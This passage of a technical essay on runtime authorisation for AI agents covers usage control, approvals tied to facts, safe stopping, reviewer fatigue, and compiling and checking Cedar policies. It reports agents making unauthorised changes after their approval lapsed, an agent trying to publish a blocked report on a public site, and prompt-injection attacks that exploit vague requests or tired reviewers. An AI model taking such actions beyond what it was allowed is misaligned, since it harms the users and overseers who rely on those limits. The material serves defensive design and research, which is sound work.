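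The shop could instead change Rule 3 so that refunds above €50 require the fraud check to have examined the refund and found nothing, rather than just to be running. That result would remain true even if the service then failed, so the €180 refund could still go out safely, as long as the order and the amount stayed the same.

Models can't be relied on to handle these changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with a prompt that permitted a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition midway. When the models received no signal of this, four of them made an unauthorised change in 25 to 34 of 36 runs each, and Claude Fable did so in 17 of the 22 runs its provider answered. A notice reduced this to at most one run each for GPT, Claude Sonnet and Fable. Gemma still went ahead in 10 runs and Qwen in 15, often because Qwen had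 sent the change before the notice arrived. A tool for checking the current status helped GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, but helped the others much less.

### Usage control

Access control traditionally makes one decision, before access begins. In 2004, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, generalised it to decisions that continue while access lasts. Their model tests three kinds of requirement:

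- Authorisations depend on attributes of the user and the resource, such as how much the agent has refunded today.
- Obligations are actions that someone must perform to gain or keep access, such as accepting a licence or, for the refund agent, reading the order.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the fraud check is running.

The system may test each requirement before access, during it, or both. Access can also change attributes, as each refund changes the daily total. If a requirement fails midway, the system ends the access, and the revocable references described earlier are a suitable way to do this.

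This works well for access that lasts, such as the agent's view of an order while a complaint is open. If Ines signs out, the harness can close the order at once. But a payment happens too quickly to interrupt. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls usage control the closest ancestor of access control for agents, but notes that its designers did not foresee programs that choose their own operations or effects that occur in other people's systems. Usage control is also hard to implement correctly. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuous checks, obligations and simultaneous requests as the parts whose intended behaviour is hard even to write down.

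### Approvals tied to the facts behind them

Human approvals can also become outdated. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the agent took an action that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose a remedy. Their example is an insurance agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves $4,800, and before the payment goes out a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their controller handles this in four steps:

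1. It records every fact, rule and authority that the approval rested on, and issues a separate permission to pay, called an allowance.
2. When one of the recorded facts changes, it cancels the allowance. Changing the fact back does not restore it.
3. It decides again on the current facts. Here, it sends the case to a senior reviewer.
4. Just before payment, it confirms that the allowance is still current, and lets no new event in between this check and the payment request.

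Rechecking the $5,000 limit would also have stopped this payout. The record is more useful when a person relied on something that no rule mentions. Suppose Omar approves a €350 refund because the customer wrote that a chair arrived broken. The customer then writes that the chair is fine after all. The refund still passes all five of the shop's rules, but an approval tied to the complaint would lapse, so Omar would have to review the refund again.

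The evidence for the design is thin. Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases by hand and replayed them as scripts, without a live agent. In 15 cases, a later change invalidated an approval. The controller detected all 15, held 14 actions before they went out, and called for compensation for one that was already under way. Bhadane and colleagues built the comparison system not to recheck approvals, so it detected none. They also wrote the rules and the expected answers, and they concede that an ordinary policy check at the moment of payment could have caught many of the same changes. The replay therefore confirms that the program follows its specification, but it does not show how often later changes invalidate approvals in a real company or how many of those changes the controller would miss.

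The controller may require more human review. It referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the comparison system. Tying an approval to too many facts can also cause needless cancellations. In a separate set of cases with only irrelevant changes, a version that treated every change as relevant cancelled five approvals, while the version with a declared list of relevant facts cancelled none. But if someone leaves a relevant fact off that list, an approval can remain in force when it shouldn't.

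### Authority that depends on current evidence

Bhadane and colleagues ask whether one approval still holds. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, applies a similar idea to everything an agent may do. A person sets an upper limit on the agent's authority, and the agent's actual authority varies within that limit according to the current evidence that it can be trusted, such as test results.

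Shajari separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies now. For example, tests may show that a trading agent works well in calm markets. During a crash, those tests are still valid, but they no longer apply to the agent's situation. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require approval for each order, or let it only make recommendations. It can restore authority when the market calms down or new tests succeed, though never past the upper limit. For the refund agent, this would make its ODD a run-time control. Switching to a new model would reduce the agent's authority until someone repeated the November tests.

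Each change in authority raises a version number. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the authority shrinks while the order waits in a queue, the final check finds version 42 and rejects the order, even though nobody has edited a policy. Shajari tested this on one prototype with a simulated broker, but did not evaluate the stronger guarantee that no change can occur between the version check and the trade. Somebody still has to declare which evidence depends on which circumstances, as with Bhadane and colleagues' controller.

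### What to do when a condition fails

The mildest response is to refuse the action and explain why. Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard tests suggested that such explanations help agents recover. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents lost permission to publish to a production system, and their instructions named a separately approved staging system as the alternative. With GPT, Sonnet and Fable, 11 of 12 runs ended with the agent publishing to the staging system, and in the other run the agent stopped.

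When an agent's action is refused and it has no approved alternative, it may try something worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this too. Refusing an action is therefore safe only if the monitor also covers whatever the agent tries instead.

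Narrower permissions let some work continue, as when Rule 3 allows small refunds during an outage. The limit has to be safe in the new situation, and the shop can choose such a limit in advance only for outages it expects.

If an agent keeps running into refusals, someone should take over. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it shuts the agent down.

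Rollback differs because it applies only after something has happened. A database can restore an earlier state, but an email can't be unsent, and the shop can only ask a customer to return a mistaken refund. Even shutdown can leave an action unrecorded. If the harness stops after sending a payment but before recording it, a restarted agent may pay again. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number that the payment service accepts only once.

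### Whether an agent can pull over

SAE J3016, a standard for automated vehicles, defines the response to a failure or to leaving the operational design domain (ODD) as the fallback. Its aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted, while a level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Like a level 4 vehicle, an AI agent that works overnight with nobody to ask must handle the fallback itself.

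For the refund agent, stopping between complaints is a good minimal risk condition, because customers just wait until Ines continues in the morning. But suppose the shop has a coding agent convert a million order amounts from euros to cents, overwriting them in batches. A rule forbids changes to the database while the backup service is down, and the service fails after 400,000 rows. If the harness stops the agent there, it follows the rule but leaves 400,000 amounts in cents and 600,000 in euros, which is worse than if the conversion had finished or never started. A €120 order could be stored as "12000", and Rule 5 would allow a refund of €12,000 on it.

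The alternatives are to finish the conversion without a backup, to reverse the 400,000 changes, or to block every program that reads the table until a person has decided. Each requires some authority after the condition has failed, so a harness that revokes all the agent's permissions at once also prevents the repair. A monitor that can only refuse calls cannot carry out the repair either, so the shop has to prepare a repair program and keep its permissions in force.

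Better still, the shop can plan the migration so that stopping is safe. If the database runs the whole conversion as one transaction, it discards the partial changes when the agent stops. If the table is too large for that, the agent can write the cents into a new column while all other programs keep using the old one. It can then stop without harm at any point before those programs switch to the new column.

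As with driving, engineers have to define the safe state in advance, and an agent may need to keep going before it stops, just as a car on a level crossing should. But a few kinds of stop, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, suit most car journeys, while each multi-step software task needs its own safe stopping points. The danger is real, since Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations on a production database.

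### When the person stops reading

Handing over to a person helps only if the person examines the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little alone because most commands are harmless. The company's experiment with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, is better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue clearly made things worse, but most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. But they were working in a test environment where mistakes had little consequence for them, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check does better.

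In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group approved every action, another saw only those that a model had flagged, and a third group began by writing its own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules.

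| | Approve everything | Model flags actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts for unrequested actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fatigue cannot explain this pattern, because the people with the most prompts were the most careful. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when prompted. Part of the gap in the last row comes from selection, since people who chose "never" for a kind of action received no prompts about it. Still, the people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall, so fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions.

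Some users give up on prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. This may partly reflect justified trust, but software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

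An attacker can exploit this by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones, a tactic that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then steadily less reliable. When every action was sent to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only 64% of actions were sent, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from how the reviewer's reliability declines, which Turan assumed and did not fit to data from real reviewers.

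If every change to a complaint voided Omar's approval, many approvals would come back to him, and he might stop reading the requests. The shop could ask him again only when a change bears on the decision, such as a new message from the customer, and show him that change next to the refund he approved.

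## Writing the specification and checking it before use

Rules for agents come from three main sources. People can write them by hand, as the shop's owner could do with the refund agent's five rules. A compiler can derive them from an organisation's written policy, which suits a larger organisation that already has a long policy document for its staff. A language model can also generate them for each task from the user's request, which suits a general-purpose assistant with no fixed job. A monitor enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one, so somebody has to check the rules for mistakes before they take effect.

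### Rules written by hand

People who know the business are best placed to write its requirements, but the work is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) discusses an agent for medical records with a written policy of 88 rules. An earlier team had coded 23 of them by hand.

Mondl and colleagues had a model translate the policy into Cedar instead, and added limits from the earlier team's code. A program checked each draft for errors and contradictions, and a second model compared its meaning with the original text. They then replayed recorded runs of the agent. Among ordinary runs that already followed the 23 hand-coded rules, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of these. Mondl and colleagues see this as a sign of better coverage, but it may also mean the rules are too strict. The researchers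 did not measure how many tasks the agent could still complete.

### Compiling a written policy with NOMOS

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for tool calls. They work at a company, Corners, that has not released the program. It has four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only choose a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and name the tools to block while that condition holds. It does this five times.
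3. A program repairs or discards defective candidates without running the agent. It also drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five attempts, and merges duplicates.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, and reports every repair and rejection.

A person has to prepare the list of conditions, the code that evaluates them, and two tables. One table records which tools can satisfy each condition, and the other records which arguments each condition depends on. The checks in step 3 need only these tables, the candidate rule and the tool descriptions.

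For example, the shop policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate the user, so the agent would never have been able to use any tool. NOMOS found the two tools in its table and exempted them from the rule.

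Such defects were common:

| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| blocks a tool needed to satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| requires confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| covers "all tools" and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |

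After the checks, the vote and the merging, ten airline rules and five shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks and the vote in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could never work. A stronger model did not solve the problem. It produced an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call.

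The checks cover one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs. They also can't detect a rule that runs correctly but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. NOMOS found this error by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. The ban would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition on the tool that reactivates a phone line would have refused none of 44 calls, so that part of the rule could stay.

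### Where the gate gets its facts

While the agent runs, NOMOS's gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so its record doesn't change if injected text persuades the agent to write "the user has approved this transfer". Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, the agent silently tried again, and the gate refused the second attempt.

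The gate trusts structured data in tool results, so if a rule allows payments to anyone in the account's history, an attacker could become a known payee by sending the account a small payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which their tests could not measure.

### How well the compiled rules worked

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because checking the compiled rules against themselves would have produced a perfect score.

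| | Airline, without → with gate | Shop, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| The same, if one confirmation may cover several changes | 36.8% → 2.6% | 13.6% → 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Both differences in task completion could be due to chance, but the airline agent was significantly more likely to succeed two, three or four times in a row. It made 116 changes instead of 353 because the gate blocked many of its attempts.

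Of the 40 remaining violations in the shop, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. If the compiler misses a clause, nothing enforces it, and checking the compiled rules won't reveal the gap. Someone has to go through the original document and check that each clause has a rule.

The airline agent completed 42.8% of tasks under 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% under rules that a stronger model had compiled, so the compiled rules were no worse than this one hand-written set.

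### Plain language into Cedar

Amazon's AgentCore service translates single sentences rather than whole documents. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, an administrator writes an English sentence that lets the user `refund-agent` process refunds below $500, and a model turns it into a Cedar `permit` rule. The guide warns against vague conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and unclear logic such as "A or B and C".

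Two checks follow. The first compares the rule with a schema that AgentCore generates from the tool descriptions, and catches references to tools and arguments that don't exist. The second uses an SMT solver to find conditions that are always or never true. In AWS's example, a refund rule can never apply because it requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the writer meant "or". Another rule allows discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which means all orders. When an operator attaches rules to a gateway, the analysis also looks for conflicts between them, such as a prohibition on refunds below $500 that cancels a permission for refunds below $100. By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem.

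AWS reports that these checks make the translations much more accurate, but gives no figures. The checks can find only rules that are defective under any reading. They would miss the earlier rule that was meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less" but required an amount below 500. They would also miss NOMOS's authentication deadlock. That rule allows requests from authenticated users, but no sequence of calls can lead to such a request, and the checks analyze only single requests.

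### A new policy for each task

Contextual agent security, or Conseca, is a design by Tsai and Bagdasarian in which a model writes a policy just before each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and folder names. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

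In one example, Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting emails. It allows sending them only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. This is much tighter than a general permission to send email, but the subject line is a poor test because it would block a reply with the subject "Server down" and allow an irrelevant email with the subject "urgent".

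The generator never reads the emails themselves, because an attacker could use one to request a looser policy. But this means that if Alice asks the agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the generator has to write a policy without a description of those tasks.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14 tasks without a policy, 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an email with a request to forward security reports to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. These results show that the idea can work, but a test with one planted email is little evidence of security.

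One objection is that this approach relies on one language model to constrain another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca assumes the policy-writing model is safe, and that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Tiffany and colleagues, whose Sapien engine also generates a policy for each task, reply that the two models do different jobs. They argue that an attacker cannot reach the generator because it reads no untrusted text, and that it only performs one short translation from task to policy, while an agent can drift off course over dozens of steps.

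The reply is convincing about injected text but less convincing about misunderstandings. In Sapien's tests, the same model wrote the policy and ran the agent. If that model misreads a request in both roles, the policy will permit the mistake. The reply also doesn't address harmful sequences of actions. Conseca checks each action separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email is harmless while flooding an inbox is not. Sapien's rules about order and history help with such sequences.

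### How generated policies fail

Most of the failures Tiffany and colleagues describe come from writing the policy before anyone has looked at the data. Besides the hotel name that didn't match the database, they report a case where a user wanted to change the "standing order" for their rent. The database stored it as a one-time payment, so a check that matched the literal words blocked the change. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed for reading.

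Sapien has the model review its first draft of the policy against a checklist, which includes whether the policy permits the necessary reading tools. When Sapien refuses a call, it shows the agent which condition failed so that the agent can try another approach. This helps only if the policy permits some way to reach the goal.

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request, by contrast, produces a wide policy, which may permit harmful tool calls. If Ines writes "sort out this complaint", the policy has to permit refunds, replacements and emails so that the agent can do its job.

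Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with Progent, which also generates rules for each task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 46.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and none with NOMOS. Twelve of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent exploited two requests, "pay the bill, like last month" and "pay the bill 'bill-december-2023.txt'". Neither request names the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request alone could not restrict who was paid. NOMOS had one rule that applied to every task and allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This rule also blocked the genuine payment in the second request, because the account number appeared only in the bill.

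This kind of rule can stop agents from completing many ordinary tasks. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, agents often have to post a link or write to a channel that they found by reading. A rule that accepts only targets named by the user blocks these along with an attacker's targets. On these tasks, NOMOS cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. The security results are probably somewhat too favorable, because AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own with knowledge of the attacks.

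The shop can combine the two sources. Its five rules would apply to every task, and a policy generated from Ines's request could only add restrictions. If her request is too vague to add any, the harness can prompt her to choose a refund or a replacement.

### Checking a policy as a whole

Testing a policy means trying selected requests, while a solver can search all of them at once. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five questions that an internal service at AWS answers about Cedar policies:

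- Does the policy deny every request?
- Does it allow every request?
- Does one policy allow everything that another allows?
- Do two policies allow exactly the same requests?
- Is there no request that both allow?

Torlak proved in Lean that the answers are right for every request that fits the schema, provided the solver is correct. On eight example applications published by Cedar's developers, a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The analysis found redundant or ineffective rules in three of the applications.

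Comparing two policies is useful when someone tidies up old rules. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer of a photo application splits one long `permit` rule into two short ones and adds a `forbid` rule for private files. The solver finds that the new version allows less than the old one, though the two look equivalent. The `forbid` rule also applies to owners, so they can no longer open their own private photos.

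The solver can also check an invariant, a statement that should hold for every request. Suppose the shop decides that a second employee's approval may replace the fraud check during an outage. A developer adds an exception to Rule 3:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount > 50 && !context.fraud_check_up }
unless { context has approver };
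```

The invariant is that every refund above €50 during an outage has a second employee's approval. Let *a* be the amount, *u* mean that the fraud check is up, *h* that the request names an approver, and *s* that the approver is someone other than the worker. Rules 1 and 3 together then allow a refund if

(*a* ≤ 200 or *s*) and (*a* ≤ 50 or *u* or *h*)

The solver looks for a request that meets this condition but breaks the invariant, so that *a* > 50 while *u* and *s* are both false:

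1. Since *s* is false, the first bracket requires *a* ≤ 200.
2. Since *a* > 50 and *u* is false, the second bracket requires *h*.
3. Any amount from €51 to €200 therefore works, as long as the request names the worker as approver.

The solver might return a €120 refund that Ines requested and approved herself. Rule 1 does not stop it because the amount is below €200. The developer can fix the exception by copying the full condition from Rule 1, which also requires the approver and the worker to be different people. The second bracket then becomes (*a* ≤ 50 or *u* or *s*), which is false for every request that breaks the invariant. The solver finds no solution, which proves that the invariant holds.

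To run this query in Cedar, the shop would write the invariant as a second policy and check whether that policy allows everything the shop's own policy allows.

### Whether the invariant is what people wanted

The corrected policy still allows a refund of minus €500, because Rules 1 and 3 set only upper limits and the invariant covers only amounts above €50. If the payment service accepted such a request, it might charge the customer. A running total for Rule 4 would also fall by €500, allowing more refunds that day. The proof is correct, but it covers only the stated invariant. The proofs by Tether's developers are likewise limited to the properties they stated.

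In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) try to get the specification right before a model writes any policy. Their system breaks the written requirements into small conditions in Cedar, and a person or another model approves each one. From these conditions, it computes a floor, the least the final policy must allow, and a ceiling, the most it may allow. If it is unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system requests clarification. A model then writes the policy, and a solver returns counterexamples until the policy stays within both limits.

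In one example, a musician shares an album online and lets band members download it. One reading of this rule gives each user a role called "band member", which would let members of any band download the album. The solver can't detect this error because every later check uses the same definition of a band member. Only a reviewer who knows what the musician meant can catch it.

AutoCedar met formal targets more reliably than it captured the intended meaning of a policy. When the tasks came with a formal target, it produced a policy that met the target in all 221 cases. In another test, which measured how well it captured the intended meaning, its policy matched an independent reference policy in 178 of 200 cases (89%), compared with 66% for the same model without AutoCedar.

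Even a reference policy can be wrong. The airline policy in τ²-bench includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but elsewhere it lets these passengers change to a better cabin if they keep their flights. NOMOS's compiled rule blocked such upgrades, and so did the hand-written reference rule that Yu and colleagues used to check it. Because both rules had the same mistake, comparing them could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it by having a model compare refused calls with the full policy. The shop could run a similar check by showing Ines and Omar a few requests near each limit, with the policy's decisions, and asking whether they agree.

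### Learning permissions from logs

An organisation with no written policy may still have records of what its agents do. Mondl and colleagues cite AgentGuardian, a 2026 system that learns access rules from such records. In the simplest version, the shop would run the refund agent under supervision for a month, list the tools and argument ranges it used, and permit only those. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that learned models of good behaviour work best where events follow predictable patterns. The refund agent's calls are much more predictable than a general assistant's.

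Logs are most useful for removing permissions that nobody needs. If the log for the PocketOS token had contained only changes to web domains, a rule based on it would not have allowed the token to delete storage. But a month of logs may miss something the agent needs once a year, such as handling a product recall. Logs also contain mistakes and successful attacks, and a policy copied from the logs permits those too. If the agent often refunded parcels that had arrived, rules learned from its logs would allow this to continue. Somebody therefore has to review learned rules, as they would rules from any other source.
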